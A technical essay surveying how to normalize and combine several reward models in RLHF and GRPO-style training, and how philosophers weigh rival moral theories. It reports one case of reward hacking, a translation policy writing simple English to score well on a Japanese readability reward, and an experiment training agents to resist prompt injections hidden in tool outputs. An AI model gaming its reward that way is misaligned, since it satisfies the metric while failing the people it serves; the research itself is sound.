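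Balashankar and colleagues estimate the share from 100 sampled replies per prompt. Their error bound puts all the estimates for a prompt within 0.14 of the true shares with 95% probability. When they plotted raw scores against ranks for ten prompts, the relation differed between prompts, so equal gaps in raw score did not mean equal changes in rank. Training on the calibrated reward gave better results than rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar results on summaries. They trained separate policies for these tasks and did not add the rewards together.

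Adding calibrated rewards would make one point worth the same under every principle, in the sense that gaining a point always means moving past the same share of replies. If the starting policy makes the four replies about the novel equally likely, the calibrated sums are 1.125 for A, 1.25 for B, 1.125 for C and 0.5 for D. B, the tactful truth, has the highest sum, and tripling the kindness scores doesn't change any of the sums.

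But the sums depend on which other replies the policy might give. Suppose it is as likely to give a fifth reply as any of the others, and this reply is truthful but sneering, scoring 5.5 for honesty and −1 for kindness. That makes it slightly more honest than the tactful truth and less kind than the blunt truth. The sums become 1.3 for A and 1.2 for B, so the blunt truth wins, even though no one's judgment of either reply has changed.

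The even spread removes information about how much is at stake, as DeepSeek's standardization within each question does. Moving past half of the replies counts the same under honesty and kindness, but it may be a trivial improvement under one and a large improvement under the other.

### Two labelled thresholds

A reference fixes one point on the scale, and fixing a unit takes two. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a result of this kind for Gaussian reward models, which give each completion a mean score r and a standard deviation s. Raters prefer the first of two completions with probability

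Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As in the Bradley-Terry model with an unknown noise level, the zero of r and the shared unit of r and s are both arbitrary.

Now suppose that people also say, for each completion on its own, whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares who say yes, and z₁ and z₂ the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹. The model implies that r − τ₁ = s · z₁ and r − τ₂ = s · z₂, which gives

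s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Two thresholds therefore determine the mean and the spread for every completion. Suppose 90% of raters call a reply at least acceptably honest and 50% call it excellent. With the thresholds at 0 and 1, the mean r is 1 and the spread s is 0.78.

This separates value from noise, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot do. If the raters' judgments became twice as noisy, s would double and r would stay the same, whereas every reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model would halve.

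The unit now depends on the thresholds. Putting them at 0 and 3 instead would triple both r and s. If a developer uses "acceptable" and "excellent" as the thresholds for both honesty and kindness, one point means the step from acceptable to excellent for each. Treating the two steps as equally important is a moral judgment that does not follow from the theorem. People can at least understand and dispute this judgment, which is harder when rater noise sets the unit.

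Fang and colleagues derived labels of this kind from model scores rather than from people. The scores came from an existing reward model, or from a weighted sum of a language model's ratings of replies on several dimensions. After subtracting the mean, they placed the thresholds at a low quantile and the matching high quantile. The unit is then the distance between two quantiles of another scorer's output, and the weights in the sum are already exchange rates between dimensions. If a developer did the same separately for honesty and kindness, one point would correspond to the same quantile range in each distribution, however important that range was. A fixed scorer also gives a completion the same label every time, while the theorem relies on the share of people who say yes.

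The extra labels improved accuracy. Among models with 3 billion parameters trained on one dataset, a Bradley-Terry model got 71.7% of RewardBench comparisons right, a Gaussian model without thresholds got 73.2%, and Gaussian models with thresholds got 78.4% to 82.1%. In a test with a smaller model, training with half of the threshold labels worked almost as well as training with all of them. Some of the improvement probably comes from the outside scorers' knowledge of what makes a good reply, which the models without thresholds did not have. The accuracy figures are therefore little evidence about whether the unit is right.

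### A zero that means safe

Human labels can give a score of zero a meaning that doesn't depend on any policy. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model of helpfulness and another of harm, called a cost model. Raters compared pairs of replies for harmlessness and also labelled each reply safe or unsafe. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

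The cost model's training loss has the usual Bradley-Terry term for each comparison and an additional term for each label,

−log σ(s · C(x, y)),

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a comparison with an imaginary reply exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0. The labels therefore set a zero for every prompt.

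They then maximize average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit. In training, the policy's reward is the helpfulness score minus λ times the cost. The procedure raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. λ is still an exchange rate between helpfulness and cost at each moment, but the limit determines it. If all the costs were three times as large and the limit were zero, the same policies would satisfy the condition, and λ would settle at a third of its former value. This is an advantage over a weighted sum, because the arbitrary unit of cost no longer matters, but it holds only when the limit is zero.

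The helpfulness model has no labelled zero and doesn't need one, since training only pushes its scores upward. The anchor therefore doesn't mean the same thing under both principles, but the method doesn't need it to, because it treats harmlessness as a limit and helpfulness as a goal. This is itself a moral position, since it implies that no gain in helpfulness can justify an average cost above the limit, and that further reductions in harm count for nothing once the policy is safely within it.

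The same design could work for the novel. If raters label praise dishonest and the other replies honest, the kindest honest reply is the tactful truth. But a limit on the average cost allows a policy to mix honest and dishonest replies. If the tactful truth has a dishonesty cost of −2 and praise a cost of +2, a policy that gives each half the time has an average cost of zero, and it is kinder on average than one that always gives the tactful truth.

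Dai and colleagues compared their method with weighted sums that used seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one property but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable λ. Over three rounds, the share of replies that human raters considered harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Each round also added new data, which in later rounds included deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies, so we can't attribute the drop to the labelled zero alone.

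Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their example, one safe reply has a cost of −0.9, and raters consistently judge another safe reply slightly more harmful. Five replies to a prompt make 10 pairs but need only 5 labels, so there are two comparisons for every label. At that ratio, the best-fitting cost of the second reply is about +0.1, on the unsafe side.

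This calculation counts each label once. Dai and colleagues' published loss includes label terms for both replies in every comparison, so the second reply's cost satisfies C = −0.9 − C, which gives C = −0.45, on the safe side of zero. The example is therefore not a strong objection to the original loss, although it would apply to a version that used each label only once. The cost model also makes mistakes for other reasons. Pandit and colleagues report that it gave +0.8 to a harmless reply about picking a lock, and they suspect that it reacts to keywords. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds put 86% of replies on the correct side of zero.

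### Amounts instead of choices

The remaining way to get a unit is to ask people how large an improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training procedure that knows only which of two completions is better can always find the language model a developer prefers. For example, two language models might each give the better completion on one of two prompts. Two developers may agree on which completions are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would supply identical data but want different models. The same argument applies to two principles that favour different completions.

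To measure the size of improvements, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two completions. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and labellers reported that naming an amount added only about 6% to 10% to the time per pair. No money changed hands. The reward model learns from the amounts by minimizing

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is the stated value of replacing y with y′. A reward gap is then an amount of money instead of a measure of agreement. Correcting the date of a film and correcting the dose of a heart drug could then get very different values.

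In one experiment, labellers judged two language models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. Training on amounts also gave a higher win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts (5.9% instead of 3.8%). These results support the claim that people can report something about importance that their choices don't reveal.

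The published unit is tied to money only indirectly, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of a developer's rewards by a positive constant does not change the developer's preferences between models. The proof covers a single set of preferences, so it does not show that two labellers' standard deviations represent the same amount of value. Before training, they also rescale the amounts to match the spread of Bradley-Terry scores, which keeps the KL penalty comparable.

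If a separate group of labellers judged each principle, the first step would discard the exchange rate between the principles. Suppose the honesty labellers' amounts have a standard deviation of $5 and the kindness labellers' amounts have a standard deviation of 50 cents. After dividing by these standard deviations, a $5 improvement in honesty counts the same as a 50-cent improvement in kindness. If one person judged both kinds of improvement and the developer divided all of that person's amounts by a single number, the tenfold difference would remain.

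Even when amounts are undivided, a dollar may not represent the same value under both principles. A rich labeller may offer more than a poor one for an improvement that matters equally to both. A labeller who judges by honesty alone cannot name a price at all, because valuing the other things a dollar can buy requires other values. Amounts from one person who cares about both honesty and kindness yield an exchange rate, but that rate comes from the person's overall judgment, not from the two principles themselves.

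For some of their labels, Whitfill and Slocum replaced money with a reference improvement, which they set to 1, and asked labellers to rate all the others relative to it. This would give honesty and kindness a common unit only if the reference improvement mattered equally under both. Some philosophers similarly try to connect rival moral theories through a judgment that the theories share.

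## Experiments that standardize each reward before adding

To anchor a reward, someone has to label replies, name prices or choose reference completions. Standardizing needs no extra labels, because it takes the zero and the unit from the scores of whatever completions the policy writes. Since 2025 several research groups have tested standardizing rewards before adding them, mostly by changing one step of the same training algorithm.

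### Scores relative to a group

That algorithm, group-relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of completions (64 in the original work) and a reward model scores them. A completion with score rᵢ then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover only that group. Training makes completions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. PPO, the older algorithm, needs a second large network to estimate what score to expect for a prompt, and GRPO uses the group's average instead.

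With a single reward, subtracting the mean cancels the free constant C(x), and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the unit. *DeepSeekMath* notes that group-relative scores suit reward models because these models also learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the standard deviation differs between questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy is right with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). This is small for very easy and very hard questions, so dividing by it gives them extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight on a small improvement in p as 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about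 10 when p is 1%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues remove this division, and another by the length of the answer, in a version they call Dr. GRPO. Lambert sees a drawback in the change because it also lowers the weight of hard questions on which the policy has produced only a few correct answers, and from which it may have a lot to learn.

### Why the larger spread dominates

Developers with several rewards usually add them first and then standardize the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove what this does in large groups. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is

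(σᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)) / (σ · σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the total. For uncorrelated rewards this reduces to σᵢ/σ. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training follows the second almost exclusively.

In the example of the weak first novel, the standard deviations are 2.77 for honesty and 1.23 for kindness, and the covariance is −1.67. The advantage has a correlation of 0.90 with honesty and −0.05 with kindness. Training on the raw sum would therefore slightly favor less kind responses.

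The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to standardize each reward within the group before adding:

A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ)) / std(Rᵢ).

| Completion | Honesty z-score | Kindness z-score | MO-GRPO: sum of z-scores | GRPO: z-score of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt truth | 1.17 | −0.75 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| B, tactful truth | 0.81 | −0.18 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| C, praise | −0.99 | 1.68 | 0.69 | −0.28 |
| D, no comment | −0.99 | −0.75 | −1.74 | −1.52 |

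Both rewards now have a correlation of 0.51 with the advantage. The earlier exchange rate of 2.25 points of honesty for a point of kindness is the ratio of the standard deviations, 2.77/1.23. It is slightly above 2.17, the rate above which praise scores higher than the tactful truth.

Ichihara and colleagues also prove that shifting or rescaling any reward leaves the order of these sums unchanged, which is not true of GRPO or Dr. GRPO. Tripling the kindness scores, for example, no longer has any effect. This invariance is convenient for a developer who doesn't know the scales of the reward models, but it is no reason to think that 2.25 is the right rate, since any fixed multiple of it would be just as invariant.

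The correlations are always equal with two rewards, but with three or more they are equal only in special cases, such as when the rewards are uncorrelated. If two of three rewards are copies of each other and the third is unrelated to them, the general formula gives correlations of 0.89 for each copy and 0.45 for the third. A developer who splits kindness into warmth and tact, and trains a model for each, could nearly double kindness's influence. Sophie's two versions of utilitarianism raised a similar problem, since the advice depended on how one counts theories.

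### Tests of MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues began with an artificial task in which an agent chooses among 50 options and receives three noisy rewards. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first reward, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The test shows that a noisy reward can hinder improvement on less noisy ones. By the published definitions, however, all three rewards are highest on average for the same option, so the task involves no conflict between goals.

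Their translation experiments do involve one. The policy had to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The table gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

| Method | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
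|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The policy trained with GRPO learned to write simple English instead of Japanese, because simple English gets an excellent score on the Japanese readability measure. Similarly, 69% of its translations into Chinese were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO.

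This is strong evidence that the raw sum was a bad target, but it is less clear how much standardizing itself helped. When Ichihara and colleagues instead added a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, the share fell to about 1% for GRPO, and its translations were preferred 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. They also tried a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, calculated from an older dataset. This worked nearly as well, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group.

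A third test paired a reward model that favours long replies with a reward for matching the length of a reference text. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. On a Qwen model, Dr. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 6.24 and lowered the length-matching score from 0.42 to 0.34. Ichihara and colleagues think it is best to stay near the starting point when both goals matter and conflict, but someone who cares more about quality than length might well accept Dr. GRPO's result. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

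### GDPO and the number of advantage levels

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) uses the same sum of separate z-scores. It then standardizes the sums again across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Its argument starts from a different problem, that standardizing the total erases differences between groups.

The paper's example has two completions per prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so a completion's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, and gives zeros if they are equal. The advantages therefore have only two possible magnitudes. Standardizing each reward separately before adding gives 0.71 to a completion that scores higher on one reward and ties on the other, and 1.41 to one that scores higher on both. This adds a third magnitude, so satisfying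 two goals produces a stronger signal than satisfying one.

This is an argument against dividing by the standard deviation of the total. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide, also distinguishes the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu, Dong and colleagues reply that with more completions or more rewards, standardizing each reward separately produces many more advantage levels than Dr. GRPO does.

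In another of their examples, three completions earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so all the totals are 1. They wrongly say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. The z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they sum to zero for each completion. With two rewards, this happens whenever all the totals are equal.

Having more distinct advantage values is not always better. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that under GRPO, with the other completions held fixed, two versions of a completion with the same total reward get the same advantage, and they treat this as a loss of information. But if the rewards share a common unit, completions with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. Giving them different advantages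 is an improvement only if the raw totals were wrong. GDPO also ranks completions within a group by a weighted sum, so it has ties too, but between different combinations of rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. In the first, a model learned to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct formatting. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

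In the second task, a model solved mathematics problems and earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO answered correctly 29.4% of the time and exceeded the length limit 6.5% of the time. With GRPO, the figures were 23.1% and 10.8%. On some of the easier benchmarks, larger models did equally well or slightly better with GRPO. In the third task, writing programs, GDPO also did better in most comparisons. With three rewards, it produced shorter answers with fewer bugs and left the pass rate roughly unchanged.

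Changing the weights had little effect. When Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. They explain that staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the policy often maximizes the length reward even when its weight is lower. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. A weight sets how much one reward counts against another in each update, but the final policy also depends on how easy each reward is to obtain.

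### CorrGRPO keeps the raw sum

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, a paper from September 2026, take a different approach to the same imbalance. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. In their example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of this sum, so it almost alone determines what GRPO divides by. They replace the covariances with correlations, which have no unit:

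A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ)) / √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ).

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between rewards i and j within the group. The numerator is still the raw total minus its mean. For the novel, the correlation between honesty and kindness is −0.49, the divisor is 1.01, and the advantages are 2.30, 2.00, −0.67 and −3.63. The order and proportions are the same as in GRPO. The raw scores still set the exchange rate between honesty and kindness, and tripling the kindness scores would still rank praise first.

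The new divisor changes how much each prompt counts. GRPO gives every group's advantages the same spread, but the new divisor has no unit, so a group whose totals differ widely keeps its larger advantages, much as in Dr. GRPO.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, whose weights they set by hand. Averaged over four benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 51.5% of problems, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at the three smaller model sizes. In tool calling, it raised the average share of fully correct calls by about 2 to 3 percentage points over GRPO.

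Their last task rewarded agents equally for finishing a user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a measure that combines the two, a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 89.6% with CorrGRPO and 60.1% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter agent scored 79.6% with CorrGRPO and 80.3% with GRPO. Hu and colleagues say their normalization does not correct misspecified rewards, and that the resulting behaviour still depends on the chosen goals and weights.

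### What the task scores measure

Some of these results don't depend on the exchange rate between rewards. On AIME, the small model trained with GDPO was both more accurate and more concise than the one trained with GRPO, so it is better however one weighs accuracy against length. *Arena-T2I Hard* reports an even clearer case, in which training on two image rewards with GDPO raised faithfulness to the prompt more than training on faithfulness alone for the same number of steps. Findings like these identify inefficient training methods, but they don't show how to choose between two policies when each does better on a different goal.

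The benchmark has its own way of weighing finished tasks against resisted attacks, which is to multiply the share of tasks finished by the share of attacks resisted. With GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter agent finished 66.9% of tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. With CorrGRPO, it finished 84.4%, and 1.5% of attacks succeeded. CorrGRPO scores much higher on the combined measure, but a bank might reasonably prefer the GRPO agent because it resisted every attack.

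The captioning results have the same feature. On a 3-billion-parameter model, Ye and colleagues' method raised scores by 5.0 points on a test of how useful captions are and by 30.2 on a test of which captions judges prefer. A rival method raised the first score by 12.6 points and lowered the second by 16.6.

Task scores can also change a lot when the exchange rate within each prompt stays the same. In the tool-calling experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues also ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Both versions add the same raw rewards, so they rank the completions of a prompt identically. Yet the format was correct 76% of the time with the division and never without it. A likely reason is that in some groups only the format differs. Totals in those groups vary little, so dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the differences. The gap of almost 30 points between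 CorrGRPO and GRPO on the agent task also arose with no change in the exchange rate between utility and security within a prompt.

Rival groups have found GDPO's advantage over GRPO to be small. In the programming tests by Hu and colleagues, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other at three of the four sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 at the fourth. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared them on science questions with three starting models. GDPO led by 3.5 points on one and by 0.1 on another, and trailed by 0.7 on the third. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a competitor's method than their own, so these comparisons probably understate GDPO's performance somewhat.

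### Weights under another name

Liang and colleagues (July 2026) also object to the principle, calling GDPO's normalization "a form of implicit reward weighting" that still makes conflicting goals compete within the same update. They are right that it is a form of weighting, since dividing a reward by its standard deviation σᵢ is the same as giving it a weight of 1/σᵢ.

They propose to train a separate policy for each reward, plus one policy for all kinds of failure, and to blend them when generating text. Leaving out the failure policy, the blend is proportional to

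π_ref(y | x) · exp(η · Σᵢ αᵢ · Rᵢ(x, y)),

where αᵢ is the blending weight of reward i and η sets the overall strength. Users can change the weights without retraining, which is a practical advantage, and the method scored 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points above the best alternative on the three models. But each αᵢ multiplies a reward whose unit still has to come from somewhere. In training, Liang and colleagues standardize each reward within its group, so it comes from the spread of the sampled completions, as in GDPO.

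Equal influence may not be desirable, because a reward can vary widely for bad reasons. Standardizing gives a reward that is pure noise as much influence as one that tracks something real. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of replies under ten safety rules. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is highest when all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences (correlation −0.93), so they give those rules less weight.

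High entropy doesn't always mean that a reward is noisy, though. The calibrated rewards of Balashankar and colleagues are spread evenly by design, so they have high entropy, but they keep the full ranking of completions. Li and colleagues also judge a rule by how well it predicts people's overall preferences. A rule about a rare but serious harm could predict them poorly and still matter a great deal.

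### Which scores the standard deviation should cover

Anyone who divides by a standard deviation has to decide which scores to include. For a Bradley-Terry model, some choices are worse than others. Let m(x) be the average score of the completions of prompt x. The variance over a whole dataset then splits into two parts:

Var(r) = Var(m(x)) + E[Var(r | x)].

The first part is the variance between prompts, and the second is the average variance within a prompt. Adding C(x) to the scores changes m(x) but doesn't change the score differences within a prompt. If raters compare only completions of the same prompt, C(x) can be any function, so the first part can be any non-negative number. These comparisons therefore don't identify the standard deviation over the dataset.

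This matters when rewards are added. Suppose honesty and kindness both have an average variance of 4 within prompts, but m(x) is constant for honesty and has a variance of 12 for kindness. The standard deviations over the dataset are then 2 and 4, although it seems the two rewards should have the same divisor. Kindness therefore counts half as much as honesty because of constants that have no basis in raters' judgments. Ziegler and colleagues normalized over samples from many prompts, but they had only one reward, so the variance of m(x) could affect only the strength of the KL penalty.

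The fixed statistics that Ichihara and colleagues tried also cover a whole dataset. Their accuracy and readability scores don't come from Bradley-Terry models and have their own zero points, so the good result may not carry over to rewards learned from comparisons. Comparing completions of different prompts would fix m(x) up to a single constant. The variance would then include differences in how easy it is to be honest about each prompt, which the policy cannot control.

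Calculating the standard deviation separately for each prompt, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do, avoids the problem because C(x) cancels. It also makes every prompt count equally. In the earlier example of the bereaved user who asks about a film, the curt reply with the right date led by 4.6 points on honesty and trailed by 1.1 on kindness. If these are the only two completions, each reward's z-scores are +1 and −1 (using the population standard deviation), so each reply's total is zero. The same would happen whenever honesty and kindness favour different replies, even if one reply gave a fatal dose of a drug and the other was slightly brusque.

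A third option is to average the variances within prompts and use one divisor for all prompts:

σᵢ² = E[Var(rᵢ | x)].

C(x) still cancels, and prompts can differ in how much is at stake. For example, a dataset might have two prompts, one about the colour of a ribbon and one about a drug. Honesty scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the ribbon prompt and 3 on the drug prompt, while kindness scores have a standard deviation of 1 on both. The pooled standard deviations are 2.12 for honesty and 1 for kindness. Dividing by them gives honesty a spread of 0.05 on the ribbon prompt and 1.41 on the drug prompt, while kindness keeps a spread of 1 on both. Kindness therefore mostly determines the answer about the ribbon, and honesty has more influence than kindness on the answer about the drug. Standardizing each reward separately for each prompt would give honesty and kindness equal spread on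 both prompts.

This seems to be the best of the three, although the spread of a Bradley-Terry score reflects how strongly raters agree and may not reflect how serious a mistake would be. The pooled figure also depends on the prompts in the dataset and the completions the policy writes, just as the untrue insult changed the exchange rate in the earlier example.

### Voting on trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman came to the pooled version through moral philosophy. They wanted each theory's influence to be proportional to its credence, whatever the scale of its numbers, and tested two ways to do this. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology counted only harm the agent caused. There is no agreed score for acting rightly in such cases,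 so Ecoffet and Lehman judged the agents by whether their choices seemed reasonable as the stakes and credences varied.

In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and the agent multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. The theories learn to vote as competing players. In the basic trolley problem, X people stand on the track, and the agent can divert the trolley towards one person. Deontology slightly prefers doing nothing, while utilitarianism prefers diverting the trolley, more strongly as X grows. But both theories learned to spend their whole budget on their favourite action, so the one with the higher credence won regardless of X. The outcome became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two such problems in a row and the theories had to save part of their budgets for the second.

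Nash voting also ruled out compromise. In another version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under utilitarianism and only slightly bad under deontology. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose it, because it is not the best option under either theory. Training was also often unstable.

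The other method, variance voting, divides each theory's values by a pooled standard deviation and weights the results by credence. Its choices depended on the stakes, and it chose the compromise when the credences were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman also derive it from Nash voting by requiring honest votes. A theory's votes must then be its values minus a constant β(s) for each situation s, divided by a single number α. Changing β(s) shifts the votes for every action equally and can't change the winner, so the theory picks the β(s) that uses the least budget. If each vote uses budget equal to its square, the best β(s) is the theory's average value in that situation. The theory then picks the smallest α its budget allows, which is the square root of the average variance within situations. The proof assumes that the agent's votes don't change which situations it meets. A separate argument from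 axioms supports equal variance without relying on budgets.

Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that harms a vast number of people. Pressing it is bad under both theories, with a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, and the agent never does it. But adding the button widens the spread of utilitarianism's values far more than deontology's, so utilitarianism has less influence on the choice between the other two options. The effect can be estimated by treating the problem as a single decision, with equal credences and X spread evenly from 1 to 10. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley if more than about 6 people are in danger. With the button, the threshold is about 32.

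Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this case. But Ecoffet and Lehman observe that the button would remain an option if a third theory favored it, however little credence the agent gave that theory. They suggest that the variance might instead cover only actions the agent takes. Training on sampled completions comes close to this, since a terrible reply that the policy never generates cannot affect the standard deviation.

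But letting the unit depend on the agent's behaviour can create a cycle. In an example by Ecoffet and Lehman, two theories with equal credence disagree equally strongly about a first choice, and each option leads to a different second choice. If the agent takes the option that the second theory ranks higher, the variances are 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The smaller variance gives the first theory slightly more influence, so the agent switches to the other option. The variances are then reversed, and the agent switches back. An agent that always picks the action with the most votes therefore never settles. An agent that took each option half of the time would be in equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a training method that they expect would find this equilibrium, but they did not test the method.

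## Formal results on giving rival theories an equal say

Variance voting belongs to a family of rules that set a theory's unit by the spread of its own values. Philosophers compare these rules by asking which gives equally credible theories equal influence on decisions. Economists have studied some of the same rules as ways to add up the welfare of different people.

### Six measures of spread

Each rule divides a theory's choiceworthiness values by some measure of their spread, so that all theories end up with the same spread. None of the rules has to set a zero point. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare six measures in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The table applies them to the four replies about the weak first novel, counting each reply once.

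| What the rule makes equal | Points of honesty per point of kindness | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Range (best minus worst) | 2.00 | B, tactful truth |
| Best minus mean | 1.57 | B, tactful truth |
| Mean minus worst | 2.97 | C, praise |
| Variance | 2.25 | C, praise |
| Mean absolute difference between two options | 2.37 | C, praise |
| Mean distance from the median | 2.97 | C, praise |

With range normalization the sums are 1, 1.07, 1 and 0, so the tactful truth ranks first, whereas the blunt truth had the highest raw sum.

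The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with two equally credible theories. One values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 90 and 100. On the raw numbers, the third option narrowly wins, with an expected value of 50 against 49.5 for the second. Rescaling the second theory to run from 0 to 10 changes the expected values to 5, 9 and 5, so the second option, which both theories rate highly, wins easily. Lockhart compared the principle to an election that counts all qualified voters equally, however strong their preferences.

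Economists call the corresponding rule for people relative utilitarianism. It sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adds up the resulting utilities. Dhillon and Mertens derived it in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. One of their axioms concerns an option that everyone considers exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. Removing that option must not change how society ranks the rest. Range normalization satisfies this axiom because the option lies between the best and worst of the others for every person. Removing it therefore changes nobody's range, although it can easily change the variance of a person's utilities.

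Still, equalizing something other than the range might also treat theories fairly. Sen suggested setting the worst option at 0 and the sum of all the options at 1, which equalizes the gap between mean and worst. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, calls Lockhart's principle arbitrary and asks why one shouldn't equalize the gap between best and mean instead.

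### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that some rules are better than others at giving theories an equal say, meaning that equally credible theories should have equal influence over decisions. They motivate this by comparing total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's well-being, with average utilitarianism, which values the mean. Suppose we choose units so that the two theories agree about worlds with one person. In a world of 8 billion people, making one person better off by one unit raises the total by one unit but the average by only an eight-billionth of a unit. Total utilitarianism would then settle almost every real decision about population, even for someone who thought average utilitarianism much more likely. If we instead chose units so that the theories agreed about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism would settle almost everything.

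One objection is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, so if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They defend it for cases where no true comparison exists, or where a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes would otherwise determine every choice. This limits its use for reward models, because a developer who already has a considered view of how much kindness can excuse a lie has no reason to give up that view for the sake of neutrality.

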